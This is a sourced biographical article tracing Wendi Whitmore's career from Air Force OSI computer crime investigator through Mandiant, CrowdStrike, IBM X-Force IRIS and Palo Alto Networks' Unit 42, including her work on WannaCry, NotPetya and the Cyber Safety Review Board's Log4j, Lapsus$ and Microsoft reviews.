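# Wendi Whitmore's career: from Air Force investigator to Palo Alto Networks Unit 42

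## Education and Air Force computer crime investigations

Wendi Whitmore is an American cybersecurity executive who has spent more than twenty years investigating network break-ins and leading investigative teams. She started as a special agent in the US Air Force Office of Special Investigations (OSI), then worked for the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike and for IBM. In 2021 she took charge of Unit 42, the threat research and breach-response group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, where she is now chief security intelligence officer, according to the company's biography, *Wendi Whitmore*.

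Whitmore has worked mostly in incident response, which means finding out how an attacker entered a computer network, removing them and restoring operations. In an interview for *Life, the universe and everything* in the Irish newspaper Business Post, she explained that companies which discover a breach usually hire outside responders, who drop in "like a special forces team". The responders establish who was responsible and what the intruder could reach, then work out how to remove the intruder and prevent the same attack from succeeding again. When Whitmore discusses her time in the Air Force, she talks almost entirely about the investigative half of this job, and she took on the repair work later, for paying clients.

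Nearly everything public about Whitmore's Air Force years comes from two interviews she gave long afterwards. One is an undated Business Post article that describes the war in Ukraine as a fresh crisis and a US review board that began work in February 2022 as brand new, so it dates from that spring. The other, which is fuller, is the ITSPmagazine podcast *From Air Force OSI Special Agent to Cybersecurity SVP*, evidently from 2024. Its host, MK Palmore, had worked with her at Palo Alto Networks and did not press her on details.

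### Degrees

Whitmore attended the University of San Diego on a scholarship from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which funds students' education in return for service as military officers. She earned bachelor's degrees in computer science and political science, according to Dark Reading's *Wendi Whitmore*, a biography from her time as a vice president at CrowdStrike. She now sits on an advisory board for the university's master's programme in cybersecurity engineering, according to Aspen Digital's *Wendi Whitmore*.

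Whitmore told ITSPmagazine that her computer science curriculum was all coding and theory, with no classes in computer security. The closest it came to her later work was a single class in computer networking.

Her biographies describe her master's degree differently. Dark Reading lists a master's in computer information systems from Webster University, while the World Economic Forum's *Wendi Whitmore* lists an M.A. in management information systems and names no university. These are probably the same degree, since the subjects are similar and each biography lists only one master's. Neither gives a year for it. The World Economic Forum biography also says she has taught graduate courses in computer science and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, but gives no dates.

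### Getting into the OSI

Whitmore had meant to be a fighter pilot and flew some aircraft through the ROTC, but she told Business Post that "frankly, I wasn't very good at it". She still owed the Air Force a period of service and had no clear idea how she would fulfill it. In her last year at university, she went to an alumni day full of officers in uniform and noticed a woman in a black suit and high heels who was carrying a gun. The woman was the Air Force's counterintelligence recruiter. Whitmore had known nothing about that line of work, but she decided to pursue it.

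She then asked special agents about their jobs. One computer crime investigator told her that every day he came to work he felt he was dealing with a criminal smarter than he was. That appealed to her. She also saw that people were starting to use mobile phones and laptops every day, and she guessed that investigations involving them would multiply, though she didn't expect them to grow as much as they have.

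Whitmore applied to be a computer crime investigator. She told ITSPmagazine that she collected letters of recommendation, went through the interviews and passed. Her assignment, however, was as an OSI special agent, with no mention of computer crime. She took this for a clerical error and telephoned the recruiting office. The head recruiter told her he had assumed the mistake was hers, because "only nerds apply for those roles", and that the job did not seem a good fit for her. Whitmore answered that she had a computer science degree, had passed all the tests and very much wanted the job. She also doubted that the OSI had many other applicants. She got the post, but she does not explain who changed the assignment or how long it took.

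SC Media, a trade publication, gives a shorter version in which someone told Whitmore, when she applied to the OSI, that it was not a role for her. Her own account is narrower and more believable. The OSI wanted her as an agent, but the recruiter doubted that she belonged in the computer speciality. SC Media paired her story with that of another woman in the field as an example of women who did not wait for validation. Whitmore does not directly attribute the recruiter's remark to her sex, but elsewhere in the podcast she talks about being the only woman in a room and the assumptions people there make. She also told Business Post how much it had mattered to see a woman doing the job at that alumni day.

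The assignment that surprised her was the normal way to start. Under current rules, all new agents take an 11-week course for federal criminal investigators in Glynco, Georgia, followed by eight weeks of the agency's own training and a probationary year in the field. Some then train in a speciality such as computer crime, but only after that year, according to the agency's fact sheet, *Air Force Office of Special Investigations*. The caption to a 2010 photograph in the fact sheet describes the same sequence, so the probationary year is not new.

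The older U.S. Air Force sheet, *Air Force Office of Special Investigations*, shows an agent looking through a stack of hard drive platters in a forensic laboratory. Whitmore's account implies that around 2002 applicants with computing degrees could compete for the speciality before they joined. If so, the recruiter had simply moved her from that route to the ordinary one.

Whitmore had fought for a place in computer crime investigations, which few people wanted. She told Business Post that two of the 34 officers in her graduating class were computer crime investigators. She may have meant her agent training class rather than her university class, since the figure would make more sense. Criminal investigations and counterterrorism had more prestige. When she introduced herself at her first office, her colleagues said they felt sorry for her and asked why a computer crime investigator needed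 a gun, and whether she was going to shoot a keyboard.

### What the job involved

The OSI has investigated serious crime for the Air Force since August 1948. The Air Force set it up at Congress's suggestion and modelled it on the FBI, and its first commander came from the staff of FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. Its agents work at most air bases but answer to OSI headquarters rather than the local commander, which is meant to keep investigations unbiased. *Air Force Office of Special Investigations* (2012), an archived U.S. Air Force fact sheet from closer to Whitmore's time, calls it a "felony-level" service that deals with criminal, terrorist and espionage threats. The OSI says most of its cases are felonies such as murder, robbery, sexual offences and drug trafficking. It also investigates fraud in Air Force contracts and pay, foreign spying, and what it calls computer infiltration.

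That range explains why Whitmore, a computer specialist, worked on so many kinds of case. A suspect in any of them might own a laptop or phone that somebody had to examine. Recovering and examining evidence from computers and other devices is called digital forensics. An examiner normally copies a drive bit by bit, computes a short numerical fingerprint of the original and the copy so that a court can check that they match, and then works on the copy. On the hard disks of the early 2000s, a deleted file often survived because deletion removed only the entry that pointed to it, leaving the contents in place until new data overwrote them. Whitmore told ITSPmagazine that she analysed the devices criminals had used and testified in "all kinds of criminal cases" as a result.

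The Defense Department had already begun to centralise this skill in 1998, when it established its Cyber Crime Center within the Air Force to provide forensic analysis and specialised training for criminal and counterintelligence investigators across the armed services. Demand has continued, and in November 2026 Wanda Jones-Heath, an Air Force cyber adviser, urged the government to invest in digital forensics so that investigators could trace attacks faster and keep pace with live incidents (Starks, 2026, *Air Force cyber official*).

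Whitmore also describes work outside the courtroom, including counterintelligence investigations, which aim to detect and stop spying by foreign services. She says she trained "assets" for counterterrorism work, a term that usually means human sources in intelligence, but does not say what she taught them. She also worked on cases of fraud against the government that she says involved hundreds of millions of dollars.

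Chad Tilbury, another former OSI agent who later worked for Mandiant and CrowdStrike, describes similar work on the personal site *chad tilbury*, listing computer forensics on hacking, abduction, espionage, identity theft and multi-million-dollar fraud. This supports Whitmore's general description of the job but is not evidence about her own cases.

### Intrusions into defence networks

The part of the job closest to her later career was investigating break-ins at military networks and defense contractors. Whitmore says intruders were taking tens of gigabytes of data at a time. She and her colleagues were still working out how to assemble "intrusion sets", groups of break-ins that share enough tools, internet addresses and habits for an investigator to attribute them to one attacker.

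Grouping break-ins in this way is a basic form of threat intelligence, the collection and analysis of evidence about who attacks computer networks, how and why. If an intruder leaves a particular program on one contractor's server, investigators can look for the same program at other contractors and may find a break-in that nobody there had noticed. Each new victim adds to what investigators know about the attacker. Much of the evidence comes from digital forensics, because the traces are found on individual machines.

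Her superiors found the subject hard to grasp. She told the ITSPmagazine podcast that they had grown up with intelligence work but not with computers, and that "cyber" was not yet a career field. She told Business Post about a boss, a former spy for the US government, who could not understand how much data had been stolen in a major breach. Whitmore told him to imagine a spy walking into a US agency and leaving with a stack of information a mile high, and his eyes opened wide. She does not say where this happened, but the boss closely resembles the Air Force supervisors she described on the podcast.

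The comparison to a mile-high stack of paper is about right for plain text. A stack of ordinary office paper that high contains about 16 million sheets. A typed page of 2,500 characters takes up about 2,500 bytes, so the stack would hold roughly 40 gigabytes, which is within the range Whitmore gives for the thefts. The stolen files would have included drawings and photographs, which need far more space per page, so the equivalent stack would have been shorter. Whitmore says her interest in explaining technical findings to nontechnical people began with that conversation.

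None of these intrusion cases can be checked. "Everything we did was classified," she told ITSPmagazine, and she names no contractor, attacker or date. The remark can hardly cover her whole job, because she also gave evidence in criminal trials, which normally leave some public record, but she names no trial either. The official fact sheets confirm that the OSI handled every type of case she mentions, and her biographies agree that she investigated computer crime there. She is the only source for the size of the thefts and the fraud, and for her own part in the investigations.

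### Length of service

Whitmore told ITSPmagazine that she spent about five years on active duty and then a few more in the reserve. Business Post reports that she started less than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and left in 2006. Those dates allow for a little over three to a little over five years of service, so her figure fits if she joined soon after the attacks but is somewhat high if she joined in the summer of 2002. She does not describe her reserve duties. The OSI now has nearly 400 reservists, some of whom work as fully credentialed agents and others as support staff.

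Whitmore went from active duty to Mandiant, then a tiny company in the Washington area. Its founder, Kevin Mandia, had also been an OSI special agent and cyber crime investigator, according to Google Cloud's *Kevin Mandia*.

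## Incident response at Mandiant, CrowdStrike and IBM

After the Air Force, Whitmore spent about fifteen years at companies that sold incident response. She told ITSPmagazine that she worked for six years at Mandiant, four at CrowdStrike and five at IBM, which fits the few dates on record. She left active duty in 2006, and Enterprise Times, a technology news site, reported that she joined IBM in March 2016. She must therefore have moved from Mandiant to CrowdStrike around 2012, the year CrowdStrike launched publicly.

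### Mandiant, about 2006 to 2012

Whitmore says she was employee number 30 at Mandiant. She first helped government clients build incident response programmes and security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for signs of intrusion. As breaches became common, her clients grew to include companies of almost every kind.

She described the job to Business Post as "a natural transition from the military", with a clear mission of investigating the most significant breaches and providing solutions. Providing solutions was the new part, because an investigator building a criminal case can stop once the evidence is in hand, but a client wants the intruder gone and the business running. An intruder who has spent months inside a network usually has several stolen passwords and more than one hidden way back in. Cutting these off one at a time warns the intruder, so responders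 generally try to find them all first and then cut them off together.

By March 2011 Mandiant had offices in Washington, New York, Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to slides by one of its consultants, Ryan Kazanciyan (2011), *SwA Forum 2011*. Kazanciyan alone had worked on more than 13 investigations of "advanced persistent threats" in the previous year. These intruders are well equipped, often work for a state, and try to stay in a network until they get the particular information they want.

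In her last post there, Whitmore was "a managing director for Mandiant's Los Angeles office", according to her Dark Reading biography. Business Post shortens this to managing director of Mandiant, but Kevin Mandia ran the company. In consulting, "managing director" is often a senior rank that several people hold, so she may have headed the Los Angeles office or been one of its senior staff. She told Business Post, apparently in 2022, that she had been building teams in Europe for 12 years, which would mean she began while at Mandiant.

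Whitmore estimates that Mandiant and CrowdStrike each had between 300 and 600 people when she left. That is plausible for Mandiant, which grew to nearly 500 employees and more than $100 million in revenue before the security company FireEye bought it, according to Mandia's biography in SICW's *Speaker*.

### The first year at CrowdStrike

Whitmore says she was also employee number 30 at CrowdStrike, and at first the only person on its services team. George Kurtz, a former chief technology officer of the antivirus company McAfee, had announced the start-up that February with two co-founders and $26 million in funding. In *CrowdStrike Launch* (2012), he argued that companies that kept losing secrets had "an adversary problem" and that the security industry was wrong to concentrate on malicious software. CrowdStrike was still developing the technology to act on this idea. Kurtz ended by appealing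 for coders, consultants and other experts who had fought intrusions by foreign states.

CrowdStrike planned to release a product in the second half of 2012, according to the AFP report *Top FBI cyber-cop joins spy thwarting startup* (2012). By the company's own timeline, it released a threat intelligence module that July. Its Falcon platform, which watches customers' computers for signs of attack, launched in June 2013, as Robert Lemos (2013) reported in *CrowdStrike Launches Security Service That Tracks Cyber-Attacker Tactics*. For more than a year before that, CrowdStrike had little to sell except intelligence and consulting.

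Consultants can investigate a breach with existing tools and bill for the work while engineers are still building the product. But the income is irregular, because clients tend to sign when they discover an intruder or when their purchasing department finally approves a contract, and the consultants draw salaries in the meantime.

Whitmore told ITSPmagazine that in what was probably the company's first year, she had recruited some very good people, but the team was missing its revenue targets at a time when the company relied on it. Then her staff began to resign. Some felt they were in the wrong job or doubted that the company would succeed. Others had come for exciting investigations and did not have enough to do. Whitmore doesn't blame them, but she remembers waking up and wondering what would go wrong that day and whether she would lose her own job.

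The team shrank to about ten people. Whitmore decided to control what she could, do the best work possible and help her colleagues. Then clients who had received proposals months earlier wanted the work to start the next day. New investigations also came in, some of them overseas. Within months she had three to four times as much work as her team could handle.

Whitmore compares the experience to a military mission and says it gave the people who stayed enormous confidence. From then on the team mostly grew. But by her account, the rescue came largely from contracts the team had bid for before the worst of the crisis, which clients happened to approve at about the same time. She is the only source for the resignations and the size of the team, but CrowdStrike's product dates support her explanation of why a shortfall in services mattered so much.

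### Who founded CrowdStrike's services team

Whitmore says she joined CrowdStrike "to found their services team". According to CrowdStrike's *Shawn Henry*, however, Henry founded the company's incident response and professional services practice. He came from the FBI in 2012, after overseeing its criminal and cyber investigations worldwide.

Reports from the time support Henry's claim. SecurityWeek's *Former FBI Exec to Head CrowdStrike Services* reported his appointment as president of CrowdStrike Services, a subsidiary that would offer incident response, assessments of adversaries and malware, and help with recovery. On 19 April 2012, AFP published an interview with him about the new job. Neither article mentions Whitmore, and her start date is not on record, so she could have joined before or after him.

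Their titles suggest how they divided the work. In a November 2015 press release, CrowdStrike (2015) quoted Henry as president of CrowdStrike Services and Whitmore as vice president. According to Dark Reading, she was responsible for all the company's professional services, and a later biography from the Australian events company ADAPT adds profit and loss, sales and recruiting to her duties. Henry most likely headed the new division, while Whitmore hired and ran the team within it. Both could fairly claim a founding role, although Whitmore's version leaves out Henry's position above her.

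The 2015 release announced a "casebook" drawn from three years of the team's investigations, nearly the whole of Whitmore's time there. In a quarter of the cases, the consultants found more than one group of attackers in the same network. Intruders who were removed tried to get back in within two days on average. Their most common first aim was to steal passwords and other credentials, which let them move around as legitimate users. CrowdStrike also reported that 57% of the organisations had discovered the breach themselves, far more than earlier studies had found. It credited mature security teams and better detection technology, but it was selling such technology itself, and its clients were not a random sample of breached companies.

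The release is weak evidence of Whitmore's own thinking. Her quotation calls for "an ongoing, evolving understanding of attacker tradecraft", a phrase that also appears in the company's list of findings.

### X-Force IRIS

When Whitmore joined IBM, she went from a company of about 300 people to one of about 440,000. She told ITSPmagazine that she chose IBM to develop leadership skills she had not needed before. The chief executives of Mandiant and CrowdStrike had founded their companies and were devoted to the mission. IBM's executives were mostly technologists from outside security, and she had to learn to communicate in their terms and find common ground with divisions that might otherwise compete with hers.

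On 16 November 2016, eight months after she arrived, IBM launched X-Force Incident Response and Intelligence Services, or X-Force IRIS, with Whitmore as global lead. The team had more than 100 consultants, according to IBM (2016), and many had worked for federal law enforcement or intelligence agencies. IBM presented the launch as part of a $200 million investment in security that year. The money also paid for a new headquarters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a "cyber range" where clients could rehearse attacks using live malware on an isolated network. IBM didn't say how much went to Whitmore's team. Enterprise Times asked where the 100 consultants were based and got no answer. It also wondered how many IBM had recruited from outside.

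The name reflects the plan to put incident responders and threat intelligence analysts in one team. An analyst who recognises an intruder's program from another case can tell the responder what that group usually steals and where else in the network to look. Whitmore had done an early version of this work in the Air Force, where she and her colleagues grouped break-ins into intrusion sets, and CrowdStrike had marketed itself on its knowledge of attackers.

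IBM argued that clients would recover faster if containment, repair and intelligence work happened at the same time. But Whitmore recalls that in 2016 many of the executives who bought security services still doubted that threat intelligence was "really a real thing" or relevant to them.

Over the next five years, her responsibilities grew from the consultants to most of IBM's services for companies preparing for an attack or recovering from one. By August 2019 she was introducing herself as director of X-Force Threat Intelligence, and in 2020 IBM described her as a vice president. The undated ADAPT biography lists her as global vice president for threat intelligence, incident response and the cyber range, and the World Economic Forum biography adds incident command. She left for Palo Alto Networks in 2021.

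### WannaCry

X-Force IRIS was six months old when WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017. WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key, and a worm, which could copy itself between computers without anyone opening a file. It spread using EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows machines that lacked a two-month-old security update. It locked computers in British hospitals, and its ransom demand appeared on station signs in Germany and cinema screens in South Korea.

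Jennifer Gregory reported Whitmore's recollections in *Wannacry*, an article IBM published about three years after the attack. Whitmore recalls her team saying "This is weird" almost as soon as the attack began. The program gave the attackers no way to tell who had paid, so victims could not expect to get their files back. One of Whitmore's first priorities was to get copies of the program, because she had to know how it worked to stop it.

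These memories need careful reading because Gregory's article confuses WannaCry with NotPetya, an attack the following month. Gregory writes that the WannaCry attackers spread their program through Ukrainian tax software, which was how NotPetya got in. The remark about payments fits WannaCry, which directed nearly all its victims to the same three bitcoin wallets, but NotPetya had a similar defect, so Whitmore could have been thinking of either.

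WannaCry earned its makers only about $386,000, or roughly a dollar per infected computer. In December 2017 the US government blamed North Korea for the attack. Whitmore called it "a huge wakeup call" because it hit global companies that had good security programmes. She told Gregory that criminals had since become more selective, sometimes spending six to 12 months studying a victim's network before attacking. A few weeks before the interview, she had seen attackers demand $25 million from a company not especially large.

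### NotPetya

The next attack began on 27 June 2017. It looked like a new version of Petya, an existing ransomware program, and demanded $300 in bitcoin. Two days later, X-Force IRIS announced that the ransom demand disguised a wiper, malicious software that destroys data beyond recovery. Mike Oppenheim, the team's global research lead, wrote the analysis with his colleague Steve Stone.

Their main evidence was a string of characters on the victim's screen. Ransomware meant to make money needs a way to restore the files. It typically encrypts them with a random key, then locks that key with a second one so that only the attacker can unlock it. The victim sends the locked key with the payment, and the attacker unlocks and returns it.

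NotPetya carried out the first half of this procedure by encrypting the files and saving the locked key in a text file on the same disk. But it also overwrote the part of the disk that starts the computer, so the victim could no longer open the text file and saw only a lock screen. The screen showed the price, a bitcoin wallet, an email address and a "Personal Installation Key" to send as proof of payment. The installation key should have contained what the attacker needed to recover the files. Oppenheim and Stone found that it was random, so the attacker could not recover the files even if the victim paid and sent the key correctly.

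At first the team saw a slim chance of recovering the documents. Someone with the attacker's private key could connect the disk to another computer, read the text file and decrypt them. On 30 June the team reported that this would fail too, because NotPetya also encrypted the master file table, the index Windows uses to find files on the disk, and did not save the table's key anywhere.

None of this proved what the attackers wanted, since they might have released the program without testing it. Oppenheim and Stone considered that explanation and rejected it because the rest of the work was so skilful. The program spread through networks automatically, using EternalBlue and a related method called EternalRomance, but the payment system depended on a single email address, which the provider soon shut down. Attackers with that much skill would hardly have built such a weak payment system if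 they had cared about the money. This is an argument from plausibility, but the discovery of a second lost key made an accident harder to believe.

The team also concluded that the target was Ukraine. The first infections came through MeDoc, tax software specific to organisations doing business there, and the attackers had planted the malware on websites popular with Ukrainian visitors. In every case that IBM analysed, the first infected machine was in Ukraine, even when the victim was an international company. This adds little to the evidence about MeDoc, since an infection that arrives through Ukrainian tax software will naturally start in Ukraine. The choice of that software is stronger evidence, because criminals seeking ransoms would have had little reason to start with one country's taxpayers.

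Whitmore led the team and helped present its findings in a podcast and a 30-minute webinar with Stone on IBM's Security Intelligence site. Her part in the technical work is not documented.

IBM named no culprit for NotPetya in 2017. In February 2018 the British and US governments blamed the Russian military, and the White House called the attack part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. These accounts agree with what X-Force IRIS had worked out about the target and purpose. In Security Intelligence's *Are You Prepared to Respond to a Destructive Malware Attack?* (2019), Whitmore was more guarded than the governments, speaking of a "nation-state or geopolitical objective" without mentioning Russia.

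In the same podcast she explained why NotPetya had hurt companies that thought they were safe after WannaCry. She called it "essentially another variant" of WannaCry, which is too loose, since the two were separate programs that both used EternalBlue, but she went on to describe the important difference. Installing the Windows update protected a computer from WannaCry, but NotPetya could also use stolen administrator passwords and PsExec, a legitimate tool for running programs on other machines, to spread from one vulnerable computer to others that were fully up to date.

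She recommended limiting where each password works. An account that controls the whole network should work only on the servers that manage it, and an account for ordinary workstations only on workstations. Administrators should also have to check out powerful credentials, which would expire after perhaps four hours. An attacker who steals a password can then reach fewer machines and has less time to do so. She also warned that many victims of NotPetya had good backups but kept some connected to the network, where the program destroyed them too.

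Whitmore put the average cost of a destructive attack at $239 million, 61 times that of an ordinary data breach, with more than 12,000 machines affected. IBM was selling help with such attacks, but she noted that the shipping company Maersk had reported losses in the hundreds of millions from NotPetya. She admired how its chief executive handled the crisis, using Twitter to tell customers that staff would deliver their goods and worry about the cost later.

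## Running Unit 42 and serving on the Cyber Safety Review Board

When Whitmore left IBM for Palo Alto Networks, the company already had the two groups that made up the team she would lead. The first was the original Unit 42, whose threat researchers had studied attackers since 2014 and published more than 650 reports. Its name comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a comic novel in which 42 is the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything. The second was Crypsis, an incident response firm that Palo Alto Networks had bought in 2020. Its consultants handled more than 1,300 incidents a year.

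Whitmore told Business Post that before Palo Alto Networks bought Crypsis, it had concentrated on its products and on building its knowledge of attackers into them. It had no responders to send to a client during a breach.

### Recruitment and the merger

Whitmore said Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, Nikesh Arora, contacted her himself. She told ITSPmagazine that he wanted to merge the newly bought consultancy with the threat intelligence group, and was looking for someone who had run a services team inside a company that mainly sold products. Whitmore had done that at CrowdStrike, and X-Force IRIS at IBM had combined responders and analysts in the same way.

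Whitmore's exact start date at Palo Alto Networks is not on record. She told ITSPmagazine in 2024 that she had been there for three and a half years, which means she joined between mid-2020 and mid-2021. Her five years at IBM began in March 2016, which suggests early 2021. She had started by 20 April 2021, when the company announced the merged Unit 42 with Whitmore as senior vice president of cyber consulting and threat intelligence.

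Palo Alto Networks' announcement, *Wendi Whitmore leads new Unit 42 organization* (2021), coincided with an online company conference where she gave a keynote on her plans. The company promised faster responses to attacks, incident response in more countries, and new services to help clients prepare, which would "closely complement" its products.

### How the merged team works

Whitmore described four kinds of work to ITSPmagazine. Consultants investigate breaches, and others help clients prepare for them. Analysts and researchers look for patterns across all cases. Threat hunters search clients' networks around the clock for new kinds of attack.

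As at IBM, analysts could use earlier cases to guide the responders, but the merged team was also meant to improve the company's products. If a responder finds that an intruder installed an unfamiliar program and sent files to a particular internet address, engineers can update the company's firewalls and other security software to recognize both and stop the same attack on other customers.

Whitmore spoke of this partly as an ambition. In 2022 she told Business Post that she wanted to put more of Unit 42's intelligence into the products, and that the key was getting developers and engineers to understand what her team was fighting. Two years later she told ITSPmagazine that breach investigations made the mission tangible for engineers who might otherwise write great code without seeing what clients were up against. She did not say in either interview how many product improvements began with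 a breach investigation.

Whitmore told Business Post that Unit 42 shared data with competitors and law enforcement and had intelligence-sharing partnerships with more than 200 international organisations.

A client who has just suffered a breach is likely to buy security products, and Unit 42's consultants work for a company that sells them. Whitmore told Business Post that clients struggled to integrate too many separate security tools and wanted an answer that "optimises their spending going forward". That may well be true, but the argument also suits Palo Alto Networks, which sells a wide range of tools designed to work together.

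Whitmore advised clients to prepare for attacks by writing down what each leader would do if the network went offline or an attacker destroyed their systems, including a second and third plan. She had spent most of her career reacting to breaches, but she said more of Unit 42's work was shifting toward preparation.

Whitmore called Palo Alto Networks "a startup within the largest cybersecurity company in the world", though it had more than 10,000 employees by the time her interviewer, MK Palmore, left. She kept a rotating list of staff for one-to-one conversations so that she could hear from people below her direct reports. She told Palmore about an employee several levels down who messaged her to ask for a job with less travel. Whitmore called and promised to look for a solution. She was pleased that a colleague had advised the employee to contact her directly, but the story also suggests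 that the consultants travel a lot.

### Cases, new regions and threat hunting

Whitmore told Business Post that more than 30% of the attacks the team investigated in its first year took place in the cloud, meaning on computing services that clients rent over the internet. She blamed this partly on organisations that kept the default settings. An organisation that copies a careless setting across thousands of rented machines gives an attacker thousands of chances. If Unit 42 was still handling about 1,300 incidents a year, roughly 400 of them would have been cloud cases. The percentage covers only organisations that hired Unit 42, so it does not measure attacks in general.

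She also described how ransomware gangs had added new ways to make victims pay. After encrypting the data and extorting the victim, they flood its website or network with traffic to knock it offline, then take the stolen information to its clients. Good backups let a victim restore encrypted data, but they don't prevent the other two tactics.

In early 2022 someone leaked years of internal chat logs from Conti, a ransomware gang that had sided with the Russian government. Whitmore noticed that the gang had trouble hiring and keeping staff, a problem she also had. She expected criminals and states to work together more closely, in what she called "public-private partnerships in crime".

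Unit 42 was expanding abroad when Whitmore spoke to Business Post during a two-week tour of the company's offices in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The expansion had begun with Britain and Ireland, France, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. The Benelux and Nordic countries were next, followed by Japan and the rest of Asia-Pacific. The expansion matches the plan in the 2021 announcement, but Whitmore gave no staff numbers for any country.

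Threat hunters assume that automatic defences miss things. Security software raises an alert for suspicious activity it recognises, but an intruder who logs in with a real employee's password may not trigger one. A hunter searches records of logins, programs and network connections for behaviour that makes no sense, such as an accountant's login being used to run an administrator's tools at three in the morning. If the hunter finds an intruder, engineers can use the findings to create a new automatic alert.

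Whitmore was also proud of a rating from Forrester, a research firm. She told ITSPmagazine in 2024 that Forrester had named her team a "leader" the week before, the top category in its Wave reports, which compare technology suppliers. She did not say which service Forrester had assessed or how the team had scored against its rivals. Still, the rating is an outside judgement, unlike most public information about Unit 42's performance under her.

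### The Cyber Safety Review Board

While building Unit 42, Whitmore became one of the first members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden had ordered the board's creation in May 2021 so that the United States would study major cyber incidents much as it studies air crashes. The Department of Homeland Security set it up, and its members first met on 25 February 2022.

The board's first 15 members were eight federal officials and seven people from outside government. Robert Silvers, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, was chair, and Heather Adkins of Google was deputy chair. Whitmore served with officials from the National Security Agency and the FBI, and with Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of her former employer CrowdStrike.

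The Board met experts, collected information that people volunteered and made recommendations. It could not punish people or force them to give evidence. Its first subject was a flaw in Log4j, which Jen Easterly, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had called one of the most serious she had seen in her career.

### The Log4j flaw

Log4j is free software that records events in a program, such as a failed login or a request for a missing web page. Java programmers usually build it into their software rather than write their own tool, and other programmers then build that software into theirs.

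In July 2013 the volunteers who maintained Log4j accepted a new feature that let it look up information while writing a log. If a message contained a reference in a certain format, Log4j followed the reference, which could lead to a server the attacker controlled, and could run whatever code it found there. An attacker therefore only had to get one line of text into a log, for example by typing it into the user name box on a login page. US government analysts gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 because an attack was simple and required neither an account nor any mistake by a user.

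The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) describes how the flaw became public. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, on 24 November 2021. The volunteers worked on the fix in public, as open-source projects usually do, so anyone following the code could have identified the flaw. On 9 December a Chinese security company used the social network WeChat to post a partly obscured picture of a working attack. The foundation rushed out its fix the next day. Within five days the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second, although some of this traffic came from researchers looking for vulnerable machines.

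Finding the software that needed repair was often harder than installing the fix. Log4j had no customer list, because anyone could download it for free. It might be inside a component of a product that an organisation had bought, where ordinary scanning tools could miss it. The buyer then had to wait for the supplier to investigate. Whitmore told Business Post during the review that the biggest challenge for organisations was understanding which software contained the flaw.

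One proposed answer is a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used these lists, and none reported having found Log4j with them. The lists described components inconsistently and lacked version information. Researchers also found four more flaws in Log4j before the end of December, so some organisations had to upgrade repeatedly.

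### What the Board found and recommended

The Board published its report on 11 July 2022. It concluded that a reviewer with the right security experience could have caught the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers did not have the resources for such a review. The organisations that coped best already knew what software they had and had rehearsed ways to assess a threat and act on it, but few organisations had done this. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, which is about sixteen people working full time for a year.

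The Board was surprised to learn of no significant Log4j attacks on critical infrastructure and to find that attackers had generally used the flaw less than many experts predicted. It acknowledged that this evidence was limited because many organisations did not record such attacks, most reporting was voluntary, and nobody kept a central count. The Board called the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

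The members also worried about a Chinese rule requiring companies to report flaws in their own products to the government within two days. This could give the state time to exploit a flaw before anyone repaired it. News reports claimed that China had punished Alibaba for telling the government too late. The Board asked Chinese officials about this, but they did not answer.

The report makes 19 recommendations. It says organisations should keep an accurate inventory of their software and keep looking for old copies of Log4j. Companies that build free components into commercial products should help pay for those components' security, and computer science degrees should teach secure programming, which Whitmore's own degree did not. Developers should supply software bills of materials, which had performed poorly but which the Board expected to improve. The Board also proposed studying an anonymous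 reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation safety.

Much of this was familiar advice, and the Board presented part of it as "existing best practices". The Board's more original contribution was to reconstruct the events and show how badly organisations had followed that advice. Whitmore's share of the work is unclear, because the members published their conclusions jointly. She told Business Post that they were identifying the organisations that had located the flaw and responded best, so that others could copy them. The report has an appendix on that subject.

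Another appendix lists Palo Alto Networks among nine organisations that did not respond to the Board's request for help or declined it. Whitmore's employer therefore made no official contribution to a review in which she took part. The report gives no reason. The company may have wanted to stay separate from her role, but Google, Microsoft and Verizon all supplied information while their own employees sat on the Board.

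The Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) called this first review a successful proof of concept. The work had taken nearly 136 days instead of the planned 90, and the members, all senior executives or officials, had made up for a lack of staff in their own time. They asked Congress for a limited power to demand evidence. They warned that Log4j had been an "easy" case because few organisations had anything to hide, whereas a company at the centre of a single breach might not want to talk.

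### The second and third reviews

Whitmore also took part in the second review, which covered Lapsus$, an extortion group that had broken into a series of large organisations. The group relied on fairly simple tricks, according to CISA's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024). In one, called SIM swapping, the attacker persuades or bribes a phone company's staff to move a victim's number to the attacker's phone, which then receives any login codes sent by text message.

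The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) lists Whitmore among 16 participants. They urged technology companies to move away from passwords and from codes sent by text message, and phone companies to make numbers harder to steal. They also called for programmes to steer young people away from cybercrime. In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against SIM swapping, and its chairwoman said it was following the Board's recommendation.

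The third review was more contentious. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into the email accounts of senior US officials with a stolen Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital passes that prove a user has logged in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work for organisations' accounts too. Microsoft could not determine how the hackers had obtained it. The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*).

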